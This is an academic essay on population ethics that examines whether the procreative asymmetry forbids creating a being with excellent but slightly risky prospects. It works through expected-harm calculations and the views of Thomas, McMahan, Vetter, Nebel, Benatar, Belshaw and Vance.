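# The Risky-Creation Objection to the Procreative Asymmetry

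## What is the procreative asymmetry?

In a risky creation case, an agent chooses between creating no one and creating one being who will almost certainly have a great life but has a tiny chance of a mildly bad one. The choice affects no one else. What does the procreative asymmetry imply about it?

The procreative asymmetry is the view that we have reason not to create a life that would be bad, but no duty or reason to create a life just because it would be good. It belongs to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will exist and who they will be. According to the risky-creation objection, the asymmetry forbids creating the being in the risky case, even though that being would almost certainly be glad to exist. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the asymmetry covers, why people believe it, and what it means to judge a life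 before anyone knows how it will go.

### Good lives, bad lives and the two halves

A good life is a life worth living, which McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, explains as one in which the good elements outweigh the bad. In a bad life, the bad elements outweigh the good. The test applies to the life as a whole, so a good life can include some suffering. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a woman, Amy, who would have sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering; her life is plainly worth living. The "mildly bad life" in the risky creation case is therefore one in which the bad slightly outweighs the good overall.

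Philosophers usually write welfare levels as numbers, with good lives above zero, bad lives below it, and a dash for nonexistence. In the simplest case in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019), Adam exists whatever the agent does, and his level is always 0. Eve, a possible person, has "—" if the agent does not create her, −1 if the agent creates her in one way, and +1 if the agent creates her in another. The dash means that Eve has no welfare level, whereas someone at level zero exists and has a life whose goods and bads balance.

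People often describe a bad life as one that is worse for the person who lives it than no life at all. McMahan thinks this cannot be literally right, because "worse" compares two states of a person and nonexistence is not a state of anyone. On his account, coming to exist in misery is bad for a person but not worse for her than never existing. His point is about how to describe bad lives and raises no doubt about which lives are bad.

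The procreative asymmetry is a pair of judgements, which *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Earl 2017) illustrates with two examples. In the first, any child a couple conceived this year would have a genetic condition that made her life very short and filled it with little besides intense pain. If nothing important is at stake for anyone else, it seems wrong to have her. In the second, the child would have a worthwhile life, with the ordinary mixture of joy and sorrow. It does not seem wrong to decide against having him.

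Thomas states the conditions more exactly. The agent has only two options, creating nobody or creating some additional people, and neither affects anyone who would exist anyway. If the additional people would certainly have bad lives, the agent ought not to create them. If they would certainly have good lives, creating them is permissible but not required. The condition about effects on others matters because most real reasons for and against having children concern the parents, the siblings or the public. Believers in the asymmetry can accept all of those reasons and deny only that the child's own future happiness creates a requirement to have the child.

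Total utilitarians hold that we ought to bring about the greatest sum of welfare. They reject the judgement about the happy child because creating a happy person adds to that sum, just as making an existing person happier does.

### Where the idea comes from

An objection to utilitarianism first brought the two judgements together. It held that utilitarians must want as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeds their misery. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that utilitarians have no such duty. Suppose the average happiness of a population is 1 and a couple could have a child whose happiness would be 2. The average would go up, but nobody would have become happier. Narveson compared this with a king who promises his subjects an increase in their happiness and then annexes a city of cheerful Martians. His subjects would rightly feel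 cheated. Narveson added that we have a duty to keep our promises but no duty to make as many as we can, and he saw no more reason to create people in order to have someone to benefit.

Narveson nevertheless held that it is a duty not to have a child who would predictably be miserable, for instance because of a painful, lifelong hereditary disease. He conceded that this looked peculiar after what he had just argued. He explained that a duty to make people as happy as possible requires only that, if someone exists, we make that person as happy as possible. A couple who have no child do not break this duty, since there is no one they have failed. But a couple who knowingly have a miserable child break the duty to prevent suffering, because there is now a person whose suffering they could have prevented.

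McMahan (1981) later named the pair of claims "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of a collection that included a newer paper by Narveson. He observed that the Asymmetry fits common sense but doubted that Narveson could justify it. In 2009, he still found it intuitively compelling and extraordinarily hard to defend.

### Reasons, obligations and the value of outcomes

On McMahan's 1981 version, there is a strong moral reason not to bring a person into existence if his life would be worse than no life at all, while the fact that his life would be worth living provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to do so. The bracketed words make the claim compatible with the weak asymmetry, on which good lives count in favour of creation, but less than equally bad lives count against it. The 2009 version omits this qualification and holds that a good life does not,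 on its own, provide a reason to create the person.

Other philosophers, including Thomas, state the asymmetry as a claim about what we are obliged to do. Earl gives Melinda Roberts's 2011 work as another example. On Pummer's version, the misery that people would suffer morally requires us not to create them, whereas the happiness they would enjoy does not require us to create them. Earl regards the choice between stating the asymmetry in terms of reasons or obligations as largely one of style. He is right about the reasons he has in mind, which are requiring reasons, the kind that can make an act obligatory. But there may also be justifying reasons, which can make an act permissible though never obligatory. Pummer believes that a happy life supplies a justifying reason, and that this reason counts in favour of creating the person. He can therefore accept the asymmetry about obligations while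 holding that a person's happiness is some reason to create her.

The asymmetry can also be a claim about the value of outcomes, that adding a bad life makes the world worse but adding a good life does not make it better. *Person-affecting moralities* (Holtug, 2004) describes the opposing view, impersonal morality. On this view welfare is good, period, so we can improve an outcome by creating extra happy individuals. To avoid this implication, many theorists have looked for person-affecting moralities, which tie what matters to effects on particular people.

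Someone can hold the claim about obligations without the claim about value. Thomas thinks it a leading possibility that the value of outcomes depends only on total welfare, so that a world with an extra happy person is better, although nobody has to bring it about. Pummer's view also allows this combination, because he denies that the fact that an act would make the world better ever creates, by itself, moral pressure to do it. The distinction matters for the risky creation case because the objection is that the asymmetry *forbids* a certain act, which challenges the claim about obligations. A defender who replies that the almost certain great life would make the world better must also explain how that affects what the agent may do.

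### Why believe it?

The most influential motivation for the asymmetry is that a miserable person has a complaint against whoever created him, while a person who was never created has none. In a talk on his paper, Thomas said that if we create someone who we know will have a bad life, that person is in some sense our victim, but if we decline to create someone who would have had a good life, there is no victim.

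Pummer illustrates the asymmetry with two cases. Pressing one button would create Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else better or worse off. Pressing another would create Zeke, who would have sixty years of suffering and no happiness. Suppose that whether an act is permissible depends wholly on what particular individuals could say for or against it from their own points of view. Then you must not create Zeke, because he would exist and have strong objections, but you need not create Eve, because if you don't, she will never exist to object.

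This argument works only if coming into existence can be bad for a person. Narveson had denied that it can, arguing that being born cannot make a child happier or more miserable because there is no earlier condition to compare. McMahan noticed that, on this view, Narveson's theory explains why we need not create the happy child but not why we must not create the miserable one. He suggested that Narveson was really relying on a requirement that there be a "complainant", an actual person for whom the act is worse. If Narveson kept this requirement but gave up the denial, he could explain both halves of the asymmetry. The argument also needs the requirement to take the form of a principle that breaking a duty always wrongs someone. If instead every duty had to be owed *to* someone, there could be no duty not to create a miserable child, because when the parents comply there is nobody to whom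 they owed it.

One may still ask why complaints should matter so much more than gratitude. Eve would be grateful if we created her, yet her gratitude seems to count for nothing in deciding whether we must. Pummer acknowledges that the rationale itself treats complaint and gratitude asymmetrically, and answers that many people find it a compelling way to think about wrongness. This answer has some force, because the principle that an act is wrong only if someone could complain of it is a general one. We can test it on promises, injuries and rescues, and the procreative asymmetry follows from it. But for someone who doubts the principle, the rationale only replaces one unexplained asymmetry with another.

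A more specific difficulty for the complaint rationale is the non-identity problem. McMahan describes a woman with a temporary condition that would cause any child she conceived now to be handicapped. If she waits, she will have a different and happier child. As long as the first child's life would be worth living, he would have no complaint, since he would otherwise never have existed. Yet it seems she ought to wait. Defenders of the complaint rationale must either accept that she does nothing wrong by conceiving now or add something to their theory, as Pummer does.

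In all these cases the agent knows who will have a complaint. In the risky creation case, she knows only that there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone will have one, and the rationale as it stands does not cover complaints that are so unlikely to arise.

### Prospects and outcomes

Thomas uses probabilities to represent the agent's state of knowledge, and takes no side on whether they should be the agent's own degrees of confidence or those that her evidence supports. A being's prospects are the possible ways its life could go, each with its probability. Its expected welfare is the sum of its possible welfare levels, each multiplied by its probability.

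Suppose that a child, if created, would have a three-in-four chance of a life at level 20 and a one-in-four chance of a life at level −8. Her expected welfare is

0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × (−8) = 15 − 2 = 13.

The figure of 13 is an average over the child's possible lives. None of them has a welfare of 13, and an expected welfare above zero does not rule out a bad life.

We judge the child's creation *ex ante* when we judge it by her prospects, before the outcome is known. If expected welfare measures those prospects, they are good, and exactly as good as those of a second child who would be certain to have a life at level 13. We judge *ex post* when we evaluate each possible outcome first and take the probabilities into account afterwards. The first child's life could turn out very good or distinctly bad, while the second child's would certainly be good, so an ex post judge may well conclude that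 the two cases differ.

A total utilitarian gets 13 whether she averages the child's welfare first and then values the result, or assigns a value to each outcome and then averages the values. The order matters when a view treats good and bad lives differently, as the asymmetry does.

The agent in a risky creation case is uncertain only about how the being's life will go. If she creates the being, it exists in every possible outcome, so it has a welfare level in each one and its expected welfare is well defined. Acts that might or might not result in someone's existence are harder to assess, because that person has no welfare level in the outcomes where they don't exist.

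The usual statements of the asymmetry include none of this machinery. Narveson wrote of a child whose misery we could predict. Frick's dissertation defending the asymmetry, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, speaks of lives that will "foreseeably" be worth living or not. That word brings in the agent's knowledge but gives no guidance about a life that could foreseeably go either way. Thomas's version has "certainly" in both clauses, and he points out that it therefore leaves open what to do under uncertainty, which we always face. Rounding "almost certainly" up to "certainly" would make it permissible to create the being in the risky creation case, but the asymmetry does not specify how large the chance of a bad life can be before such rounding is unjustified. Strictly, neither half of the asymmetry applies to this being, because it is not certain to have a good life or a bad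 one. Any verdict on its creation has to come from a further principle about uncertain lives.

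## Why does the asymmetry seem to forbid a very good gamble?

The best-known principle that implies both halves of the asymmetry is the harm-minimisation view, the view that we should choose the option with the least total harm. Thomas, who credits it to McDermott's 1982 work, uses it to show how hard it is to extend the asymmetry to uncertain lives. The most natural extension forbids creating a being with superb prospects.

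### The harm-minimisation view

The basic form of the view covers only choices without uncertainty. If a person exists under an option, the harm that option does to her is how much better off she would have been under the alternative that is best for her. If no alternative would have been better for her, the harm is zero. The total harm of an option is the sum of the harms to everyone who exists under it, and we ought to choose the option with the smallest total.

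Nonexistence counts as level zero in these comparisons. Take Thomas's simplest case, in which Adam's level is always 0. If the agent creates Eve at −1, Eve is one unit worse off than if she had not existed, so creating her involves one unit of harm. Not creating her involves none, so the agent ought not to create her. If the agent would instead create Eve at +1, neither option involves any harm, because Eve is not below zero if she exists, and we don't count harms to her if she doesn't. Both options are therefore permissible, as the asymmetry implies.

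The two halves of the asymmetry depend on different parts of this definition. If we gave nonexistence no level, even for comparison, Eve at −1 would not be worse off than in any alternative, so creating her would harm nobody. This is the gap that McMahan found in Narveson's theory. If we instead counted harms to merely possible people too, not creating the happy Eve would involve one unit of harm, and the agent would have to create her. The view yields the asymmetry because it compares existing people with their own nonexistence but doesn't count harms to people who never exist.

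This is close to a quantified version of the complaint rationale, in which the size of a person's complaint is the amount by which she could have been better off.

The harm-minimisation view has faults unrelated to risk. Thomas borrows an example from Jacob Ross in which the agent has three options. Under the first, Adam has 10 and Eve does not exist. Under the second, both have 20. Under the third, Adam has −200 and Eve has 100. The second option is plainly the best, and the view favours it in a choice between it and either of the others. When all three are available, though, the first option contains 10 units of harm, because Adam could have had 20. The second contains 80, because Eve could have had 100, and the third contains 220. So the view requires the agent not to create Eve, because of a terrible third option that nobody would take.

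This fault can't explain the verdict on risky creation, because it appears only when there are three or more options, and a risky creation case has two.

### Eve and the coin

Thomas calls his risky creation case "Anti-Natalism", after the view that it is wrong to have children. The agent either creates no one or creates Eve, whose quality of life then depends on a coin toss. Eve gets a life at level 100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and a slightly bad life, at −1, if it lands on its edge. Thomas says only that the chance of this last outcome is fantastically small. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, and heads and tails are equally likely.

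| | Heads (0.49995) | Tails (0.49995) | Edge (0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not create Eve | — | — | — |
| Create Eve | 100 | 100 | −1 |

Eve's prospects are about as good as anyone could ask for. Her expected welfare, if the agent creates her, is

0.9999 × 100 + 0.0001 × (−1) = 99.99 − 0.0001 = 99.9899.

The tiny chance of the bad life makes expected welfare about a hundredth of a point lower than it would be with a certain life at 100, and nearly all of that drop comes from the slightly smaller chance of the life at 100.

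The harm-minimisation view, as it stands, does not apply here, because it is a rule for choices whose outcomes are known. The obvious way to extend it is to choose the option with the least expected harm. An option's expected harm is calculated by multiplying the harm in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results.

Start with creating Eve. If the coin lands heads, she has 100, which is more than the zero she would have had by not existing, so there is no harm. Tails is the same. If the coin lands on its edge, she has −1 and would have been one unit better off had the agent not created her, so the harm is 1. The expected harm of creating Eve is therefore

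0.49995 × 0 + 0.49995 × 0 + 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001.

If the agent does not create Eve, she does not exist whichever way the coin lands, so there is nobody to harm and the expected harm is 0. Since 0 is less than 0.0001, the agent ought not to create Eve.

Thomas takes this as a reason to reject the rule. Any real person might have a bad life, so he thinks the rule amounts to a "radical and, I think, unwanted form of anti-natalism". McDermott's own rule for risk implies the same thing about Eve, while Meacham's, which compares expected welfare, has problems in other cases.

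### Any risk, any reward

Nothing in this derivation depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the probability of the bad life, let the bad life be at level −*b*, and let the good life be at level *g*. Then

expected welfare of Eve = (1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *b*

expected harm of creating Eve = *p* × *b*

expected harm of not creating Eve = 0.

The good life, *g*, appears only in the first line, so making it larger doesn't change the expected harm of creating Eve. That harm is *p* times *b*, which is above zero as long as both *p* and *b* are, so creating her is wrong. If we raised the good life to a million and lowered the chance of the bad one to one in a billion, the expected harm would be 0.000000001, and the agent still ought not to create her.

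With the levels in Thomas's case, 100 and −1, Eve's expected welfare is 100 − 101*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below 100/101, or about 99%. By expected welfare alone, her prospects would be good even if the bad life were nine times as likely as the good one. By the test of expected harm, however, creating her is permissible only if *p* is zero.

Under the rule, the agent ought to choose the option with the least expected harm, however small the margin. At such low probabilities the agent goes wrong by only 0.0001 of a unit, which may soften the verdict but does not make the gamble permissible.

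The rule forbids the gamble because Eve would not exist if the agent did nothing, not because the rule is cautious about risk. Suppose that Eve already exists, with a life at level 0, and that the agent can toss the coin for her on the same terms: 100 on heads or tails, −1 on the edge. The expected harm of tossing the coin is still 0.0001. The expected harm of leaving Eve alone is now 0.9999 × 100 = 99.99, because she exists in every outcome and would very probably have been 100 units better off. This is nearly a million times the expected harm of tossing, so the rule *requires* the agent to toss the coin. The only difference between the two cases is that, if the agent does nothing, Eve's row contains zeros when she already exists and dashes when she does not.

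### Vetter's table of duties

The philosopher Hermann Vetter drew a similar conclusion about fifty years earlier, without using probabilities. In *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, Vetter (1969) argued that the basic postulate of utilitarianism breaks down when we decide whether someone should come into existence, and that utilitarians need further axioms. The axioms he proposed imply that having no children is "morally preferable" if we consider only how the child's own life would go.

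Vetter set out the reasoning in a table in a two-page note in *Mind* (1971) replying to Narveson. By Vetter's summary, Narveson had concluded that if we can foresee neither that a child will be unhappy nor that it will make life worse for others, we have no duty to have it or not to have it. Vetter accepted both halves of Narveson's asymmetry but denied that they leave us free to choose in such cases.

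| | The child would be happy | The child would be unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Have the child | No duty fulfilled or violated | Duty violated |
| Do not have the child | No duty fulfilled or violated | Duty fulfilled |

If the child would be happy, having it and not having it are equally good. If the child would be unhappy, not having it is better. Decision theorists say that not having the child *dominates* having it, because it is at least as good in both cases and better in one. They generally regard dominance as a compelling reason to choose an option, provided that the choice does not influence which case is true. That condition holds here, since having the child does not affect whether it is the sort of child who would be unhappy. Vetter added that we can never be certain that a child would not be unhappy, so the argument covers every child.

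Vetter's argument does not require that fulfilling a duty earn moral credit. One might object to the entry "duty fulfilled" because, on Narveson's analogy with promises, fulfilling a duty earns none. A couple do not improve their moral record by declining, year after year, to have miserable children. But if we change the lower right-hand entry to "no duty violated", the upper right-hand entry is still a violation, so not having the child still dominates.

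The entries for the happy child matter more. There is no duty to have a happy child and no duty not to, but the two options may still differ in other ways that bear on the choice. If a life at level 100 and a life at level 50 were each exactly as good for Eve as not existing, they would be exactly as good for her as each other, which is false. So a happy life and nonexistence can't simply be tied. If they are not tied, not having the child does not dominate in the strict sense, and the argument needs a principle stronger than ordinary dominance.

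Vetter's conclusion is also milder than Thomas's, because "morally preferable" leaves room for acts that are worse than the alternative but still permissible. The table contains no probabilities, so it gives the same result whether the chance of unhappiness is one in two or one in a billion. Vetter accepted this result in the 1969 paper and still recommended it after taking the parents' utility into account.

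### Nebel's three settings

Nebel (2019), in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, makes the missing principle explicit. He defends the view that a bad life is worse for a person than not existing, while a good life is incommensurate with not existing, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. This view explains the asymmetry because creating a miserable person makes things worse for her, whereas creating a happy person does not make things better for her. Nebel then raises the objection that this view makes having children wrong, and he thinks the objection can arise in three settings.

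In the risky creation case, we could create a single person whose life would "almost certainly" be wonderful but "might, with some probability, not be worth ...", and nobody else would be better or worse off. Intuitively, creating her is permissible. Yet on Nebel's view, creating her might be worse for her and could not be better for her. So the act might seem worse for her *ex ante*, and it might seem wrong.

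The calculation of expected harm implies that the agent ought not to create Eve. In this version of the objection, Nebel's objector adds that Eve's prospects are *bad for Eve*, or at least worse for her than not existing. That is hard to believe, since her expected welfare is 99.9899. The added claim also prevents a defender of the prohibition from saying that Eve's prospects are excellent but other considerations forbid us to give them to her.

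The objection also arises without uncertainty when we create many people. If we create many happy people and one person whose life falls just short of being worth living, the act is worse for that person and better for nobody.

The remaining setting involves a single life that is sure to be good but has some bad in it. Nebel's account of why a good life isn't better than nonexistence relies on conditional goods, which are good for a person only if some condition holds. If your nose itches, for example, it is better for you to be able to scratch it. But having an itch and scratching it need not be better than having no itch, and having an itch you can't scratch is worse than either. If the goods of life are like this, then each frustrated desire makes a person's life worse in one way than never existing, and no satisfied desire makes it better. Every actual life contains some frustration,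 so the reasoning that forbids creating Eve would also forbid creating anyone, even someone certain to have a wonderful life. This contradicts the half of the asymmetry that permits us to create happy people. Someone who holds the asymmetry and accepts this account therefore has to reject some step in the reasoning.

In each setting, the objector compares two options along several dimensions. These are the interests of each person when there are many people, the possible outcomes when there is one uncertain life, and the good and bad parts when there is one certain life. The objector assumes that an option is worse, or wrong, if it is worse along some dimension and *no better* along any other. Nebel calls this relation pseudodominance. Ordinary dominance is stricter because it requires the better option to be *at least as good* along every dimension. The two relations differ when things are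 incommensurate. For example, nonexistence is no worse for Eve than a life at 100, but it isn't at least as good either. Nebel avoids the objection by rejecting the assumption, which can rule out every available option at once.

### Which premises come from the asymmetry?

Expected harm, Vetter's duties and Nebel's dimensions lead to their conclusions by different routes, but the arguments share the following premises about Eve:

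- The chance of a bad life counts against creating her, however small it is.
- The chance of a good life gives no reason to create her.
- The chance of a good life does not offset the chance of a bad one.
- Nothing else is at stake.

If all four are true, there is one reason against creating Eve and none in favor. To conclude that creating her is wrong, we must also assume that an unopposed moral reason makes an act wrong even when the reason is extremely weak. This seems fair for most acts. If I expose a stranger to a tiny risk of harm when nothing counts in favor of doing so, I act wrongly, though only slightly. But it sounds odd to call creating Eve gratuitous, because the premises set aside the great life she would almost certainly have.

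The bare asymmetry does not imply the prohibition. One possible rule forbids creating Eve whenever *p*, the chance of the bad life, is above zero. Another forbids creating her only when her expected welfare is below zero, and otherwise permits but does not require it. If *p* is 0, both rules permit creating Eve but do not require it. If *p* is 1, both forbid it. Both rules therefore satisfy the asymmetry, in Thomas's formulation, for lives that are certain to be good or bad. But in the coin toss, where *p* is 0.0001, the first rule forbids creating her and the second permits it. Someone who accepts the asymmetry needs some other argument to choose between them.

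The objection adds to the asymmetry the modest premise that a chance of a bad life counts against creation. According to the asymmetry, it is wrong to create a life that will certainly be bad, and we ordinarily think that if an outcome counts against an act, so does a chance of it. For example, speeding past a school is wrong even when no child runs into the road. One could treat very small chances, say those below 1 in 5,000, as zero. The agent could then create Eve, but the prohibition would return if the chance of a bad life were 1 in 1,000, even though her expected welfare would still be 99.899.

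Some versions of the asymmetry, such as McMahan's (2009), include the claim that a good life gives no reason to create someone. Thomas's version does not, because it is about obligations, and an act can be optional even when there is some reason to do it. On a view like Pummer's, which counts happiness as a justifying reason, Eve's almost certain great life counts in favor of creating her, so the agent's one weak reason against it is no longer unopposed.

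By stipulation, nothing else is at stake in this case. When real people decide whether to have a child, the parents' own interests matter, and under the harm-minimisation view they can reverse the verdict. Suppose a couple would each have a life 3 units better with a child, and the child would have a 1 in 100 chance of a life at −20. The expected harm of having the child is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The expected harm of not having it is 6, all of it to the couple, so the view requires them to have the child. Thomas's phrase "radical" anti-natalism therefore fits the view best where nobody else has an interest in the choice. But the reversal is hardly reassuring, because the couple ought to have the child for their own sake, and the child's 99% chance of a good life is no part of the reason.

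That leaves the denial of offsetting, which no standard statement of the asymmetry contains. The asymmetry itself depends on one kind of offsetting, since it counts a life with some suffering as good if the good in it makes up for the bad. The derivation allows this within each of Eve's possible lives, but does not allow the good in one possible life to make up for the bad in another.

The complaint rationale seems to support the denial, but only on the assumption that Eve has a justified complaint if the coin lands on its edge. On this rationale, her gladness to exist if the coin lands heads doesn't count, and if the agent never creates her, there is no complaint, however the coin would have landed. Weighting the possible complaints by their probabilities then gives the expected harm. But the agent could reply to the Eve whose coin landed on its edge that she gave her a gamble almost any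 sensible person would take on her own behalf, with a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of a wonderful life. The harm-minimisation view excludes this reply because it measures the complaint by the outcome alone.

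## Could the verdict simply be accepted?

A defender of the asymmetry could accept that it is wrong to create Eve. Some philosophers already think it wrong to create almost anyone. Others could say that creating her is wrong considering only her welfare, but that other reasons usually make having children permissible. However, most arguments for these positions rely on something other than a tiny chance of a mildly bad life, so they support the verdict on Eve less than one might expect.

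### Benatar's pinprick

David Benatar is the best-known defender of the view that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) starts from four claims. The presence of pain is bad, and the presence of pleasure is good. The absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that good, but the absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody. He then compares a person's existing with her never existing.

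| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

As far as pain goes, never existing is better. As far as pleasure goes, Benatar thinks existing has no real advantage, because nobody misses the pleasure if the person never exists. On his view, never existing is therefore better in one respect and worse in none, however brief the pain and however long the pleasure. Belshaw (2024), in *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry*, quotes Benatar's remark that even "a single pin prick" makes it better not to start a life.

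Benatar's reasoning supports the verdict whether or not Eve's life at level 100 would contain any pain. It would presumably include a few headaches, in which case his reasoning counts against creating her even if the coin is sure to land heads. If it would be free of all pain, the edge would be the only outcome with any pain in it, and his reasoning, extended to prospects, would count against creating her because of that outcome alone. But someone who holds the procreative asymmetry can't rely on this reasoning, because it also implies that it is wrong to create a person who is certain to have a great life with one pinprick in it.

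Benatar defends his four claims by pointing to what they explain. For example, we are sad about suffering in distant lands, but we don't regret that uninhabited places contain no happy people. He says the claims also explain why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. Those two judgements don't include the permission to create happy people, the part of the asymmetry that Benatar rejects. Critics also dispute his comparison of the two columns, because it never lets the pleasures of a life make up for its pains.

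In *Debating Procreation* (2015), written with David Wasserman, Benatar conceded that this argument shows only that coming into existence is always a harm, not that creating someone is always wrong. To show that creating someone is wrong, he relies on a separate argument that human lives are much worse than people think. That argument does not count against creating Eve, whose life, by stipulation, would almost certainly be great.

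### Is the middle position stable?

Belshaw agrees that starting a good life is wrong when nobody else's interests are at stake, but for a different reason. He thinks "permitted but not required" is an unstable position. Even a good life has bad parts, and each of them gives us some reason not to start it. If the good parts give us reasons on the other side, those reasons will sometimes be stronger, and then we ought to start the life. If they don't, nothing opposes the reasons against starting it, and we ought not to.

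McMahan suggested that the good parts of a life might cancel the bad ones without giving us a reason to create it, though he admitted that this looked "strikingly ad hoc". Belshaw objects that the bad parts are still there. If we could remove them from a future life and leave the good parts alone, we would have reason to do so.

Belshaw prefers to ask whether the good *compensates* anyone for the bad, as when someone puts up with dental work to enjoy ice cream again. On his account, only a person, meaning a being who can look ahead and want a future, can be compensated this way. Newborns can't look ahead like this, and every human life begins with some pain that nobody is yet able to accept for the sake of something later. He concludes that, leaving aside other people's interests, we ought not to start such lives.

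Belshaw argues that later happiness does not make up for this early pain. He imagines a creature that lives for four years, suffers somewhat and dies. A second creature forms from its remains and lives a good life for decades. The second creature is glad that the first one lived, but nobody was required to create the second, so Belshaw thinks its happiness can't justify the first one's pain. He then imagines a single creature that hibernates after four years and wakes up transformed, like a butterfly. He sees no moral difference between the two stories, or between them and ordinary childhood, in which the change is only slower.

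This is the weakest step. With two creatures, one suffers and the other benefits, whereas in an ordinary life the same individual does both, which is usually what makes compensation possible. We think it right to give a baby a painful injection for the sake of the health she will enjoy at thirty. Belshaw gives up much of common sense about babies. He holds that a painless death is not bad for a newborn and that, if we consider only the newborn, we ought to end its life before it suffers further. Benatar, who opposes starting lives but not continuing them, replied that these premises were far more controversial than his own.

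The dilemma also leaves out justifying reasons, which might counter the case against starting a life without ever making it obligatory to start one. Belshaw thinks that any reason to do something is also a reason to make some sacrifice to do it, though he gives little argument for this. If he is right, a reason that could never make anything obligatory would make no sense.

Even if Belshaw's argument succeeds, it does not depend on the coin. If Eve would start life as a baby, the argument implies that creating her is wrong because of her earliest pains, whichever way the coin lands. If she would come into existence fully formed, Belshaw has no objection to a life that turns out good, and he does not discuss whether a small risk of a bad one would change this.

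### Consent and serious harm

In *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Vance accepts that most human lives are worth living. But he objects to exposing a child, without her consent, to a high risk of severe *pro tanto* harm, meaning harm in one respect that benefits in other respects may outweigh.

Vance lists twelve lifetime risks for a child born in the United States, including an 8.5% chance of debilitating chronic pain, a 12% chance of being raped, a 29% chance of severe physical violence from a partner and a 0.65% chance of dying before the age of five. The risks add up to 81.2%, but many people fall into more than one category, so Vance conservatively estimates the chance of a life that is harrowing, tragically short or both as "at least 25%".

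He does not calculate the reduction. Overlap alone could not bring the total below 29%, the largest single figure, so 25% is cautious in that respect. But the 29% includes anyone whom a partner has ever kicked, punched or slammed against something. Such violence is always a serious wrong, though it does not always make a whole life harrowing. Four of the twelve items, which contribute 20.5 points, are chances that the child will seriously harm someone else. Vance has a separate objection to creating people who will do this, but it does not apply to a case in which nobody else is affected.

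Vance argues that a good expected result does not excuse the imposition. He imagines a world in which everyone drops dead at 40. Barry, an amateur gene editor, releases a virus that gives people 80 more years on average but causes something horrific, such as multiple sclerosis or suicidal despair, in a quarter of them. Most of the victims still gain overall. Vance expects many readers to think that Barry acts wrongly. He thinks that parents do something worse, because Barry at least saves people from death at 40, while parents only confer a benefit on their child.

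This argument doesn't apply to Eve, because her risk is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 4 and the bad outcome is mild. In a note, Vance allows that we may impose a negligible risk of severe harm on others to secure significant benefits for them, and he compares sober driving with drunk driving. He also thinks that procreation could become permissible if the world became safe enough. If the objection were extended to *any* harm imposed without consent, it would apply even to a child who was certain to have a great life, because every life contains some harm.

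Vance has one further argument that does apply to Eve. According to his Moral Caution Principle, if it is unclear whether an act is permissible but clear that refraining is permissible, we ought to refrain. His example is a junkyard worker who thinks there is a 25% chance that a child has climbed into the next car to be crushed. The worker plainly ought not to crush it. Someone unsure about the risky-creation verdict could reason the same way and decline to create Eve.

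The principle applies only if refraining is clearly permissible. According to total utilitarianism, the agent ought to create Eve, and by a wide margin, so anyone who gives that theory some credence should doubt that leaving her uncreated is clearly permissible. The principle is also very strict, since it rules out any optional act that someone has made a respectable case against.

### Wrong only as far as her welfare goes

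A milder way to accept the verdict is to say that Eve's welfare gives the agent a reason not to create her, but that reasons of other kinds can outweigh it. Thomas allows for this view when he says that one might interpret the asymmetry as a *pro tanto* principle, which other considerations can override. For instance, if the survival of humanity matters apart from anyone's welfare, we might have to ensure it even though the asymmetry does not require us to. He limits his own claims to what we ought to do as far as something like impartial beneficence goes.

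Meacham uses such outside reasons to defend the harm-minimisation view in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*. Critics had objected that the view would require us to stop having children and let humanity die out, since some future people will have bad lives and the view gives no weight to the good lives of the rest. Meacham replies that our strong reaction to this example comes from thinking about what people want, a right to procreate and the value of the species' survival, none of which bears on whether good and bad lives count asymmetrically. He adds that decisions *not* to have children also have far-reaching effects, and that we have no reason to expect less harm from them.

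For a single being, the outside reasons need not be strong, as the case of the couple who would be better off with a child showed. Thomas is sympathetic to outside considerations, but thinks it unclear whether they could outweigh the harm in potentially trillions of bad future lives. The answer may depend on which considerations are involved. Parents' wishes grow with the number of births, as the expected harm does, while the survival of the species is a single consideration however many people it takes. Neither is certain to carry over to beings without parents or a species, such as AI systems.

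Eve's case excludes the outside reasons by stipulation, so they cannot help there. Meacham's remaining defence is to suggest that the prohibition no longer seems wrong once we remove those reasons. He tests this on a cleaner example, in which a deity can create either of two worlds full of well-off people who will go on reproducing indefinitely. One world also contains two extra people, one arbitrarily well off and the other with a life just barely not worth living. On the harm-minimisation view, the deity should leave the pair out, and Meacham reports that he no longer finds this incorrect.

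But the deity's example differs from Eve's in a way that favours the prohibition. One member of the pair is certain to have a bad life and gets nothing in return, while someone else enjoys the great one. In the coin toss, the person who bears the risk will almost certainly have the great life. So one can side with the deity's victim and still think that Eve's creator did right by her.

### Changing one factor at a time

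To examine the intuition that creating Eve is permissible, we can separately vary the probability of the bad life, how bad it is, and how good the good life is. The rule of least expected harm forbids creating her in every row below.

| | Chance of bad life | Bad life | Good life | Expected harm | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 99.9899 |
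| Likelier bad life | 1 in 10 | −1 | 100 | 0.1 | 89.9 |
| Worse bad life | 1 in 10,000 | −10,000 | 100 | 1 | 98.99 |
| Smaller good life | 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.009899 |

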